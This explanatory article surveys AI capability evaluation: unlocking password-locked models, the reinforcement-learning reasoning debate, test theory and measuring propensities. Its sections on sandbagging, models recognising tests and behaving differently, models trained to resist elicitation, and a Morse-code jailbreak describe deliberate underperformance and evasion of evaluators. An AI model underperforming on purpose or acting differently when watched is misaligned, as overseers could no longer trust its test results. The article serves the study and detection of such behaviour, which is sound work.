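Even correct demonstrations can be hard for a model to imitate. The models that explained faults in programs fell short of their full score when they learned from the reference explanations, but came very close to it when they learned from the strong model's explanations. An evaluator of an ordinary model has no samples of that model's best work to train it on, so a result below the model's limit may be due to the style of the demonstrations.

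As a check, the researchers fine-tuned locked models on the weak model's answers. This should have left the locked models' scores unchanged, but they rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Training can apparently weaken a lock slightly even when the examples are bad. The effect was too small to explain more than a fraction of the gains from good demonstrations.

### From one lock to another

An evaluator may have good demonstrations for only some of the tasks that matter. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore fine-tuned models on 512 demonstrations from one area and tested them on other areas. Some of these models had a different password for each area.

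Demonstrations from one area usually unlocked the others too, even when the passwords differed. In mathematics, demonstrations from a single category or level of difficulty worked as well as those from all of them. The effect also carried over between programming and mathematics. On MMLU, it varied by subject. The researchers suggest that it was easier for the models to learn whether to answer correctly in general than whether to do so in a particular subject such as biology. But the locks with several passwords were also less secure and let through more of the ability without a password, which may have made them easier to open.

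When the researchers left one area out of the locking, the model still performed badly there, and demonstrations from that area were no more effective than usual. A tester therefore can't count on finding an area that the locking didn't affect.

All of these locks came from fine-tuning a finished model, which might produce only a shallow change. To check this, the researchers built small models with 18 million weights that applied a series of functions to four digits. They trained some on locked data from the start and locked others afterwards. Fine-tuning still unlocked the models locked from the start, but it needed two to four times as many examples.

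Greenblatt and colleagues had trained most of the strong models specifically for each task, which may have made good answers unusually easy to bring out. An ability hidden by ordinary training could be harder to recover. Their results are best read as evidence that fine-tuning can find a hidden ability quickly, not as an estimate of how many examples another model would need.

### Rewards without demonstrations

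Sometimes nobody can demonstrate a task well, particularly when the model may be better at it than its testers. If the testers can still recognise a correct answer, they can use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

In one method that Greenblatt and colleagues used, the locked model answered 640 problems, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64 answers. They repeated this 50 times. The method recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and on explaining faults. It worked less well in mathematics, because the models were imitating Pythia-1B, which almost never solved the problems.

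The starting success rate matters so much because training needs correct answers to reinforce. If 1% of a model's answers are correct, the first round of 640 should contain about six correct ones. If only one answer in 100,000 is correct, the chance of finding any in all 50 rounds is about 27%, since 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^32,000 is about 0.27.

In the most extreme case, the researchers trained models to produce random tokens unless the prompt contained the password, much like the imaginary program UNIFORM. Reinforcement learning could not recover the hidden ability because there were no good answers to reward, but fine-tuning on demonstrations was only slightly less efficient than usual. If reinforcement learning brings no improvement, the model may lack the ability, or it may never have produced a success to learn from. Fine-tuning on a few mediocre demonstrations before reinforcement learning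 often helped, because the model then produced some good answers to reward.

The reward also has to match correctness. Greenblatt and colleagues tried replacing a score of 1 for correct programs and 0 for incorrect ones with a grade from another language model. The locked models improved faster at first, but their programs later got worse because the highest-graded answers were not always correct.

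Later studies also favour demonstrations. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared several techniques on password-locked models, including worked examples in the prompt, training against refusals and fine-tuning on demonstrations. According to *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026), which summarises this comparison, methods based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective. Jang and colleagues also found that some models could resist elicitation by reinforcement learning after being trained to do so. Fine-tuning on demonstrations quickly recovered these models' abilities, so a tester who has good demonstrations should not rely on rewards alone.

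### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

Researchers know that a locked model had the ability before they started, but they don't know this about an ordinary model. That uncertainty has led to a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers now use to improve reasoning. In this training, a model gets a reward for each correct answer to problems that a program can check. Its scores in mathematics and programming often rise a great deal, and the dispute is over whether it has gained new abilities or only uses its old ones more often.

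Yue and colleagues argued for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They compared several families of models before and after this training, using several training methods and tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. They measured pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k tries. The trained models did better when k was small, but the original models did better when k was large.

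Suppose, for example, that a test has 100 problems and the original model has a 2% chance of solving each one. After training, it has a 60% chance on each of 70 problems and no chance on the other 30.

| Tries per problem | Solved by the original model | Solved by the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 42% |
| 10 | 18% | 70% |
| 60 | 70% | 70% |
| 256 | 99% | 70% |

Nearly every user would prefer the trained model, but the original model solves more problems when both are given enough tries. Training has concentrated the trained model's answers on approaches that usually work, so it uses other approaches too rarely to solve the problems that need them.

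Yue and colleagues also examined the models' reasoning and found that the original models could already produce the lines of reasoning that the trained models used. They concluded that the original model sets the limit of what this training can achieve. A language model gives almost any text some probability, so this conclusion means something only if the original model gives the trained model's reasoning a high enough probability to matter in practice.

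Researchers have found that distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger teacher, can introduce new patterns of reasoning. Greenblatt and colleagues also used demonstrations from a stronger model, GPT-4. Teaching is a poor explanation for the trained model's improvement after one or four demonstrations, but it would be a better explanation after a million.

### Objections to the large-k comparison

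One weakness of this comparison is that a model can reach a correct answer by bad reasoning. Suppose a mathematics problem has 20 plausible answers and a model picks one at random each time. In 100 tries, it has a 99% chance of giving the right answer at least once. With a large k, the original model may therefore get credit for guesses. Researchers can correct for this by counting a success only when the answer is right and the reasoning is sound. If the original model's advantage then disappears, the advantage was not evidence of better reasoning. Guessing is less of a problem in programming, where few wrong programs pass a thorough set of tests.

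The result may also depend on how the training is organised. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disagrees with Yue and colleagues, arguing that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can extend a model's reasoning beyond the original's. A curriculum usually starts with easier problems and moves to harder ones. Suppose a problem requires two steps, and the original model gets each right once in 1,000 tries. If the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem once in a million tries, so training on that problem alone would almost never produce a success to reward. If the model first practises the steps separately until it gets each one right 90% of the time, it can then solve the whole problem 81% of the time.

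Whether this would be a new ability depends partly on how ability is defined. Most accounts require some reliability, and a success rate of one in a million is too low to be of any use. By that standard, the trained model can do something that the original could not. Even in the earlier example with 100 problems, a model that goes from 2% to 60% has gained an ability if the threshold is 50%. Someone who does not require reliability could say that training only made the two steps more frequent, since the original model could already take both.

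The dispute was still open in 2026, and it probably has no single answer. Training that rewards a model only for problems it can already solve occasionally will mostly make those successes more frequent. Training on a well-planned series of problems could lead the model to combine existing skills to do something the original model would almost never have done.

To find out what the original model could do, a tester should run it many times on the problems that only the trained model seems to solve. If the original produces even one sound solution in 1,000 tries, the training made the model succeed more often at something it could already do. If it fails every time, its success rate under those conditions is probably below 0.3%, and the ability may be new.

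### Sandbagging

The reason for a model's poor performance has made little difference to the method so far, but it matters more if the model does badly on purpose. Greenblatt and colleagues note that the word "sandbagging" comes from sport, where players sometimes underperform to gain an advantage later. They also mention Volkswagen, which concealed its cars' high emissions. An AI company could likewise train a model to hide a dangerous ability from an auditor. A model might also hold back without being trained to, if it had goals of its own and realised that a high score would lead to restrictions.

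If a model might sandbag, or deliberately underperform, then failing a test is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack an ability, and a model with the ability passes the test 95% of the time when it tries. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to about 5%. If there is also a 10% chance that a model with the ability would sandbag and so always fail, the chance that it has the ability after one failure is about 13%.

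More tests of the same kind hardly help. If sandbagging were impossible, ten failures in a row would make it almost certain that the model lacked the ability. With a 10% chance of sandbagging, there is still a 9% chance that the model has the ability, because a sandbagging model would fail all ten tests. To lower that chance further, the tester needs a different kind of evidence, such as the results of fine-tuning the model on demonstrations.

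### When a model recognises a test

To do badly only in tests, a model has to distinguish them from ordinary use. Jang and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which leading models could tell when someone was evaluating them. A model could use almost any regular difference between test questions and real ones. In a variation on the password experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems well in English but badly when the problems were in Spanish and used a different notation for formulas. The language and notation worked like a password. Training on a few correct solutions in Spanish was enough to unlock this model too.

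A model that recognises when it is being tested can produce misleading results even if it isn't sandbagging. For example, it might follow rules more strictly or refuse more requests in a test than in ordinary use, so it could give harmful answers to real users much more often than it does in tests. It can also score higher if it works more carefully on questions that look like an exam.

A tester can check whether a model performs differently on tests by rewriting real requests to look like test questions, without changing the tasks. If the model succeeds on 80% of the originals and 50% of the rewritten versions, its test score is a poor guide to its ability. Equal scores suggest only that the features the tester changed don't affect performance, since the model may be responding to other signs of a test.

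### Detecting sandbagging

Researchers have tried to detect sandbagging by injecting noise, which means making small random changes to the model's weights. This should usually lower the score of a model that is doing its best. In a sandbagging model, the noise may disrupt whatever is holding the score down, so a higher score is a warning sign. Jang and colleagues report that noise injection could detect models they had trained to underperform, as could monitors that read the models' reasoning or watched only their actions. They conclude that simple forms of sandbagging are detectable, which leaves open whether more sophisticated forms are.

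Detecting sandbagging is harder when investigators don't know which models to suspect. The UK AI Security Institute studied this situation in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team prepared ten models, some of which hid an ability, and one team of investigators tried to identify which ones did. Fine-tuning gave positive results, but the institute advises caution because password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag to pursue their own goals.

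Other methods also looked promising, including adding noise and searching a model's internal numbers for signs of sandbagging. But the researchers tried these only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging, and this made it much easier to find a measurement that separated those models from the rest. The researchers therefore don't regard these successes as strong evidence that the investigators could have won under realistic conditions.

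The study also does not give general error rates for any method, because ten models are too few. A team that judged ten independent models without a mistake could still have a true error rate as high as 26%. The models in this game were also less varied than independent ones, because the sandbagging ones all came from a single base model. The tests had clear right answers, and sandbagging may be harder to detect on more open-ended tasks, according to the study.

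Missed sandbagging and false alarms both matter when a method is used on real models. Suppose a method catches 90% of sandbagging models and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. If one model in 50 sandbags, only about 16% of the flagged models are sandbagging, but a developer who ignored the flags would miss nearly all the real cases.

Fine-tuning can also cause false alarms, because an honest model may improve by learning from the demonstrations. Investigators can reduce this risk by fine-tuning a similar model on the same demonstrations, choosing one they have good reason to think is honest. If both models improve by five points, the demonstrations probably taught them something. If four demonstrations raise the suspect model's score by 40 points and the other model's by two, the suspect model very probably had the ability already. Investigators would still need other evidence to show that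 it held back on purpose.

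## Measuring capability and propensity separately

Sandbagging is an extreme case of a common problem. Almost any test score depends on both what a model can do and what it tends to do, and the score alone doesn't show how much each contributed. For example, a reading test might have 100 questions, only 50 of which the passage answers. For the other 50, the correct response is to say that the passage doesn't contain the answer. Model A finds 45 of the 50 answers but makes up answers to all the remaining questions. Model B finds only 20 answers but correctly declines to answer 25 of the unanswerable questions. Both score 45%, although A is much better at finding answers. If A can also recognise when an answer is missing, an instruction to check the passage first might double A's score but barely change B's.

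### A score needs a theory of ability

Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that a score is evidence of capability only under some theory of what being capable means. For a simple task, the theory is obvious. A program that calls every patient healthy is 99.9% accurate at detecting a disease that affects one person in 1,000, but no doctor would call it capable, because it finds none of the sick patients it is meant to find. The meaning of a high score is much less clear on a broad benchmark, where one question may require factual recall, a good command of language and several kinds of reasoning.

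The oldest theory is classical test theory, which psychologists developed for people in the early twentieth century:

φ = θ + ε,

where φ is the observed score, θ is the true score and ε is random error. The errors average zero and have nothing to do with the true score. Jo and Wilson point out that nearly all AI benchmarks rely on this theory without stating it, because they report the average number of correct answers and treat every question as equally informative. Under the theory, more questions give a better estimate. A model with a true score of 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points on 100 independent questions, but less than half a point on 10,000.

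Item response theory, which many standardised exams use, also takes account of differences between questions. It commonly gives the probability of a correct answer as

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the ability of the person or model, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the probability of success rises with ability. With a = 1, θ = 1 and b = 0, the probability of success is 0.73. It falls to 0.50 when b = 1 and to 0.12 when b = 3. Under this theory, two models with the same accuracy can have different abilities, because a correct answer to a highly discriminating question counts for more.

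Other theories divide ability into skills. To work out 3 + 4 − 1, a pupil needs both addition and subtraction. A cognitive diagnostic model estimates which skills a pupil has mastered, allowing for slips by pupils who have the skills and lucky guesses by those who don't. Jo and Wilson applied two such theories to one set of answers from seven language models. Under one theory, poor film recommendations could only be explained by weak social reasoning. Under the other, a lack of world knowledge could also explain them, and the models scored markedly higher on social reasoning. This difference in scores came entirely from the theories.

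### Errors that do not average out

All these theories treat departures from a person's usual level as noise. That is fairly reasonable for people, who get distracted on one question and guess well on another. Jo and Wilson argue that it is wrong for language models, whose scores shift systematically with the wording of questions, the sampling settings and the context. They extend classical test theory accordingly:

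φ_i = θ_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + … + ε_i,

where θ_i is the true score on question i, x_i is its wording, h stands for settings such as the temperature, and c for context such as the system prompt. If a benchmark's style of wording costs a model 8 points and the system prompt adds 3, a model with a true score of 70% will score about 65% however many questions the tester adds. Only the random error ε_i shrinks.

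A tester can try to cancel the effect of wording by asking each question in many ways. This works if the effects average to zero across all the ways people would naturally ask the question, but nobody can check that without a complete list of those ways, and no such list exists. A typical benchmark has just one wording per question, usually written by the same few people, so the effects are likely to all push in the same direction.

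Jo and Wilson tested how much a question's wording affects a model's accuracy. They used seven small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and eight tasks, such as choosing which of two words comes first in the alphabet and spotting the sarcastic sentence in a pair. They compared each model's accuracy on the original wording with its accuracy across 20 rewordings of each question. The two differed by up to 15 percentage points, in either direction. On a rhyming task, the original wording gave too low a score for one Llama model and too high a score for the largest Qwen and Gemma models. Some rankings also changed. On questions about causation, the smaller of two Gemma models scored higher than the larger one with the original wording but lower across the rewordings.

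A 15-point shift is too large to be sampling error with this many questions, but wording alone may not explain all of it. The rewordings also changed the order of the answer options. In one published example, the original options for a word that rhymes with "declare" are "beer" and "wear", but the reworded options are "bear" and "wear", which both rhyme with it. This may be a misprint, and human annotators had checked the prompts, but a mistake like this in the data would change the question itself.

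The paper also reports that performance on a single question typically varied by 10 to 50 points across rewordings. This is weaker evidence because the models seem to have answered each rewording only once, at a high temperature. A model that gets a question right half the time regardless of wording would show a spread of 50 points on this measure.

Some engineers reply that they don't need a theory of ability, because they use benchmarks only to check quickly whether a change to a model helped. Others care only whether a score predicts how the model will do in real use. Both positions are sensible for those aims. A bank that tests a model on its own customers' questions, under its own system prompt, can use the average score without deciding what it measures. A theory becomes necessary when someone uses that average to claim that the model is good at reasoning, or to predict its performance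 under a different prompt. For such claims, Jo and Wilson want evaluators to publish an "Evaluation Card" that explains what a higher score means, which skills the questions require, which conditions the test varied or held fixed, and whether the conclusion holds under another theory.

### Measuring ability against fixed levels of difficulty

Item response theory has a practical drawback for AI. Testers usually estimate question difficulty from the results of a population of test-takers. The population of AI models changes with every release, much faster than human populations do, so a model's estimated ability can change because other models have joined the comparison.

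Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, avoid this by rating the questions themselves. Each of their 18 rubrics describes levels from 0 to 5 and above for one kind of demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science or understanding other minds. A question that requires tracking another person's false belief might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. They used GPT-4o to apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

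A model's ability on each scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. To keep other demands from distorting the result, the researchers leave out questions that demand more on any other scale than on the one being measured. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Repeating the level 5 questions 500 times each would have lowered its average to below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3, because repeating questions doesn't change the success rate at any level. The estimate could still change if new level 5 questions were harder than the old ones in a way the rubric doesn't measure.

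The scales also help explain failures. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is 2 and the question demands 4. Two of the scales cover other sources of difficulty. "Volume" reflects how long a question takes a competent person. A question with ten additions requires no more mathematical ability than a question with one, but it gives a model ten chances to make a mistake. "Atypicality" reflects how unlikely it is that the question, or one like it, has appeared elsewhere, which helps show when a model may be relying on memory.

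To test whether the levels could predict performance, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier for each of 15 models. The classifier used a question's levels and how hard its answer is to guess to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They measured its accuracy by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen question the model got right a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen question the model got wrong. Random guessing gives 0.5. The classifiers averaged 0.84 on familiar kinds of question, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model fine-tuned to make the same predictions from the questions' text also reached 0.84 on familiar kinds but 0.79 on new tasks. It took 300 hours to train for each model, compared with four seconds for the classifier.

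This is good evidence that the levels capture something real about difficulty, but some claims made for them go further. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* reports that the study, published in *Nature* in April 2026, resolves the debate about whether AI can reason, because the conflicting results came from tests that demand different levels of the same abilities. That probably explains many of the conflicts, but people who disagree about what reasoning is will also disagree about the rubric. The battery's web page, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, promises profiles of AI systems "comprehensively explaining what they can and cannot do". But the profiles come from test performance, so if a model refuses level 3 questions about chemistry, or invents answers as Model A does, its measured ability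 will fall even if it has the knowledge.

### Too much and too little of a tendency

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues proposed a way to measure propensities separately from capabilities in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (February 2026). In their model, more capability always makes success more likely, but a propensity helps only within a certain range. For example, an assistant can fail by being so cautious that it declines questions it could answer, or so bold that it answers questions it should decline.

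One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. These are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the second option is correct if the aim is to maximize average winnings. A very cautious model will take the $10, and a reckless one will gamble on the $500. On a scale of risk aversion where positive numbers mean more caution, the band for this item runs from −3 to 1. The upper limit is closer to zero, presumably because the certain $10 is a more tempting mistake than the $500 gamble.

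For a model with propensity θ and an item with a band from b_l to b_u, the probability of success is

P(success) = σ(a′(θ − b_l)) × σ(a′(b_u − θ)) / σ(a′r)²,

where r = (b_u − b_l) / 2 is half the width of the band, and a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 is an adjusted discrimination. The first factor is small when the model has too little of the propensity, and the second is small when it has too much. Dividing by σ(a′r)² makes success certain in the middle of the band.

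For the risk item, r is 2. With a = 1, a′ is about 1.65 and σ(a′r)² is about 0.93. At θ = 1, the first factor is almost 1 and the second is 0.5, so the probability of success is about 0.5 / 0.93, or 0.54.

| Risk aversion (θ) | Position | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | Lower limit of the band | 0.54 |
| −1 | Middle of the band | 1 |
| 0 | Inside the band | 0.90 |
| 1 | Upper limit of the band | 0.54 |
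| 3 | Far too cautious | 0.04 |

Without the two adjustments, success would peak at 0.78 on this item and at 0.39 on an item with a band one unit wide. That would be wrong, because a narrow band makes an item less tolerant of bias without making it harder for an unbiased model. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a red pot and a blue pot of money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. A model with no preference for red should choose correctly in both cases.

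Capability is the special case of this model in which too much of a quality can do no harm. The upper limit is then infinite, and the formula reduces to the one from item response theory. The band also depends on what counts as success. For someone who needs exactly $10 for a bus ticket home, the guaranteed $10 is the right choice, so a model that takes it is not too cautious.

### What the propensity experiments found

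Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured four propensities: preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion or extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to give opinions on things one doesn't know about. They tested GPT-4o, o1 and ten open models from the Llama, Gemma, Ministral, Qwen, Nemotron and DeepSeek-R1 families. For each propensity they used about 250 multiple-choice questions, all easy enough that a wrong answer would usually reflect a bias rather than a lack of ability. Each model answered them with no system prompt and with seven system prompts, ranging from one that demanded an extreme bias in one direction (−3) to one that demanded the opposite extreme (+3).

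The researchers then found the value of θ that best explained each set of right and wrong answers. If a model succeeds on items with bands from −3 to 1 and from −1 to 3, but fails on items with bands from −3 to −1 and from 1 to 3, its propensity is probably near 0.

Without a system prompt, the models differed considerably. Llama 3.2 had a risk aversion of −2.79, which is close to reckless, while one of the DeepSeek models was at 1.10. Most models followed the system prompts closely, with a correlation of at least 0.9 between the bias specified in the prompt and the measured bias. There were exceptions, such as Nemotron's introversion, where the correlation was only 0.12. For o1 under one extreme prompt, the estimate was −13.68 with an uncertainty of 393, so the answers gave practically no information about its position on the scale.

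To test whether propensities improve predictions, the researchers used 360 questions like those in the reading test, half of them unanswerable from the text. They first trained classifiers on the 18 demands from Zhou and colleagues. Adding each question's band for ultracrepidarianism raised the average AUROC by just under 0.02, whether the system prompt made the models timid, neutral or overconfident. The researchers also tried six existing benchmarks that weren't designed to measure propensities. When the classifiers had seen questions from all six, annotations for three propensities made no significant difference. When the classifiers were trained on five benchmarks and tested on the sixth, the annotations raised AUROC by 0.019 on average and improved it for 10 of 12 models.

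A gain of 0.019 means that when the classifier compares one success with one failure, it correctly identifies the success about 19 more times per 1,000 pairs. The gain is real but small, and most of the predictive power still comes from the capability demands. We should expect small gains on exam questions because they give a model few chances to be reckless or sociable. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more for agents that work for a long time or deal with people, but they have not yet tested this.

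The paper's abstract goes further and claims that propensities estimated on one benchmark predict behaviour on held-out tasks. The classifiers learned from the questions' propensity bands, not from the θ measured for each model. The result therefore supports the view that a model's response to such demands carries over between benchmarks. It is less direct evidence that Llama 3.2's θ of −2.79 on questions about gambles would predict how it handles a customer's pension.

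### A battery of 28 propensities

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) extended the method with a battery covering 28 propensities, including conscientiousness, need for power, competitiveness, altruism and respect for tradition. Most of the 28 come from research on people. Experts wrote a rubric for each propensity, and GPT-4o then wrote 8,376 multiple-choice items. GPT-5.1 judged the band of each finished item without being shown GPT-4o's target band.

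The two bands matched exactly for 30.5% of the items and were within one level at both ends for 83.2%. The second figure is easy to achieve. There were six kinds of intended band, in equal numbers. Three ran from −3 up to 0, 1 or 2, and three ran from −2, −1 or 0 up to 3. A rater that could tell only which extreme an item was meant to detect could always answer "−3 to 1" for the first three kinds and "−1 to 3" for the others. It would match exactly on 33% of the items and be within one level on all of them. These figures therefore don't show that GPT-5.1 can distinguish mild from strong biases, though it may well be able to.

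All six kinds of band also extend to one end of the scale, so each item is designed to detect only too much of a propensity or only too little, unlike the gamble, where both extremes lead to mistakes. Testers can still locate a model on the scale by combining items of both types.

Romero and colleagues describe the battery as a starting point. They have not used it to measure any AI system, and they have no independent standard for judging which bands are correct. They have not yet tested whether "need for power" and "power" as a value are separate propensities in a model, as psychologists believe they are in people. They also leave for later work how propensities show up in agents and whether a model's propensities stay stable over a conversation.

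### Stable traits or followed instructions

A sceptic can object that these experiments measure obedience. If a system prompt tells a model to avoid all risks and it then takes the certain $10, it has shown the capability to follow an instruction, which is little evidence of its character. Llama 3.2 still tended to hold back from answering when the prompt told it to be overconfident, and the researchers could not tell whether it was resisting the instruction or was too weak to follow it. In that case, the test failed to separate capability from propensity.

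The system prompts help check the measure, because a measure of risk aversion that didn't change when a model was told to be reckless would be useless. But a measure can pass that check even if a model's risk aversion isn't stable. The values without a system prompt are better candidates for stable traits, though each comes from one set of similar multiple-choice questions. Jo and Wilson's objection to single wordings applies to propensities too. For now, Llama 3.2's value of −2.79 describes only how it answered those questions. It would be reasonable to call it a risk-seeking model if the value stayed near −2.79 after testers reworded the questions, translated them and replaced them with real decisions.

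Stability matters for applying the result to other conditions or describing the model's general tendencies. A company that always uses the same system prompt can measure the model's behavior under that prompt.

Language models do much of the measuring in these studies, which is a separate worry. GPT-4o rated the questions for Zhou and colleagues and was also one of the models they tested. In the February study of propensities, GPT-4.1 set the bands and identified which option each model had chosen, and the researchers used AI tools to generate the questions. These models could agree with one another and still be wrong if they all share a mistaken idea of what caution looks like.

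GPT-4o's ratings on the capability scales agreed closely with the consensus of five people, averaging 0.86 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. They also predicted successes and failures on new tasks, which meaningless ratings could not do. The case for the propensity ratings is much weaker because they have improved predictions only slightly so far. Asking people to rate a few hundred of the items would be an inexpensive way to strengthen that case.

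### From capability to conduct

Separate measurements also guard against inferring "will" from "can". If a model is able to do something harmful, it doesn't follow that it often will. The rate at which an agent does something in ordinary use is

P(opportunity) × P(attempt, given an opportunity) × P(success, given an attempt).

A capability test estimates only how often an attempt succeeds. If an agent succeeds in 95% of its attempts to delete a customer's database, has the opportunity in half its jobs, and makes the attempt once in 1,000 opportunities, it will delete about five databases in 10,000 jobs. If it makes the attempt once in ten opportunities, it will delete about 475. Its capability is the same in both cases, so the 95% alone shows only that the rate of harm is somewhere between zero and 95% of jobs.

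Elicitation makes it especially tempting to infer propensity from capability. A tester who tries 40 prompts and finds one that makes the agent delete a database has shown that the agent can do it. The success rate under that prompt does not measure how often the agent would do it for ordinary customers, who will probably never write anything similar. A headline saying that an AI "deletes databases" would be true as a description of what it can do, even if the agent had never deleted one outside a test.

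A system can also fail to use a capability it has. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe a system that is excellent at assigning staff to tasks but biased by age or gender, so it regularly produces a worse schedule than the best one it could produce. An employer who tested it only on anonymous staff lists would measure its ability well but would poorly predict the schedules it produces when it can see age and gender.

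The record of ordinary use is the best evidence about an agent's conduct, though it is weak evidence about its ability. If the agent has completed 10,000 independent jobs without deleting a database, the deletion rate for jobs of that kind is probably below 0.03%. This estimate holds only while the conditions stay the same. In the February experiments, a new system prompt often moved a model from one end of a propensity scale towards the other, with no change to its weights. A company that rewrites its agent's system prompt therefore has to start a new record of how often the agent deletes databases, although it already knows that the agent can delete them.

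## Judging a claim that a system cannot do something

No single result can prove that an agent is unable to delete databases, though one deletion is enough to prove that it can. People who claim that a system lacks an ability have usually looked for it and found nothing. Their claim is more credible the more likely their search was to find the ability if the system had it.

### What a failed search is worth

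Call that likelihood the detection rate, d, and let π be the probability, before the search, that the system has the ability. If a system without the ability never appears to succeed, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it has the ability after a search that finds nothing:

P(ability, given that the search found nothing) = π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + 1 − π)

Suppose the prior probability π that the system has the ability is 0.3. If the system has it, ordinary use might reveal it only one time in ten, because few users ask for it and safeguards stop most of those who do. Not seeing the ability in ordinary use then lowers the probability from 0.3 to 0.27/0.97, or about 0.28. Strong elicitation might reveal the ability eight times in ten, so if it fails, the probability drops from 0.3 to 0.06/0.76, or about 0.08.

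| Search that found nothing | Detection rate | Probability of the ability, starting from 0.3 | Starting from 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 10% | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Strong elicitation | 80% | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Near-perfect elicitation | 98% | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Two people who agree about the search can still disagree about the model because they started with different probabilities. Someone who starts at 0.7 ends the strong search at 0.32, slightly above where the other person began. The starting probability therefore needs to be justified, for example by how close the previous model came and how much better the new one is at related tasks.

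A second search helps only if it can find what the first one missed. Suppose two searches each have a detection rate of 80% and both find nothing. If their failures are independent, the probability that the system has the ability falls from 0.3 to about 0.02. If the second search would catch only 30% of the abilities that the first overlooked, because the same team tries similar prompts, the probability falls only to about 0.06. The 3/n bound doesn't correct for this overlap, because it covers only the conditions that the testers tried.

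Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) judged in the *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities, that current tests were not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. They mention a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions when users asked in Morse code, a behavior people discovered only after its release. A search that didn't include codes or ciphers would have had almost no chance of finding this, even if it had run for months.

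### Estimating the detection rate

The figures of 10% and 80% are made up. To estimate a real detection rate, evaluators could repeat the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game with more models, including password-locked ones, and count how often a team of investigators finds the hidden abilities.

If the team finds the ability in 16 of 20 models that have it, the search's estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 94%. Preparing 20 models takes a lot of work, but the interval is still wide. If a real model had a 0.3 probability of having the ability before the search, a failed search would lower that probability to somewhere between 0.02 and 0.16.

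The search's success rate may also be wrong for this model, because deliberately locked models may be unusually easy to unlock. If the search would find only 40% of abilities hidden in other ways, a failed search leaves a probability of 0.20 that the model has the ability. A team that is good at recovering hidden arithmetic skills may also be poor at recovering chemistry skills.

A developer can check the estimate by counting how often its past claims of inability turned out to be wrong. These cases involve real models and abilities, so they avoid the problem of artificial locks. However, the count includes only abilities that somebody eventually found, so the developer's record will look better than it is.

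### What a claim of inability should state

Suppose a developer announces that its model can't break into company networks. The claim could be about the model's weights or about the product built on them, and it could be based on a month of expert work or an afternoon. A reader who doesn't know these details can't assign the testing a detection rate. The table gives an invented example of a claim with enough detail to judge.

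| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Breaking into a simulated company network without setting off an alarm, with success in 10% of attempts counting as the ability |
| System's boundary | One version of the weights, with a command line and standard security tools |
| Access to the weights | Testers could fine-tune the model and read its token probabilities |
| Safeguards | Filters off, and a version without refusal training |
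| Budget | Five specialists for 20 working days, and up to two million tokens per attempt |
| Methods tried | Thirty prompts, two scaffolds and fine-tuning on 200 demonstrations |
| Attempts made | 25 on each of 40 networks, with 20 successes, and with refusals and crashes listed separately |
| Estimated elicitation gap | Four percentage points, so the best possible success rate is probably about 6% |
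| How long the claim stands | Four months, or until someone releases a much better scaffold |

The 10% threshold suits an attacker who may get only one try, but not an attacker who can test exploits in private. Carro and colleagues add that a report should identify who or what scores the answers. If the scorer is another language model, it should ideally come from a different family than the model under test, because models tend to score their own output more favourably.

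Testers can estimate the elicitation gap from earlier models. If outsiders later raised the success rates of three previous models by two, four and six points without changing the weights, four points is a sensible guess for the next one. Testers can estimate the claim's expiry date from similar evidence. In the example, the measured rate is 2%, so the best possible rate is probably about 6%. If better tools have been raising older models' success rates by about a point a month, this model could reach the 10% threshold in four months.

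### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives them one way to comply. The Code's section on dangerous capabilities, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers most of the items in the table. The Code's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and named models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples.

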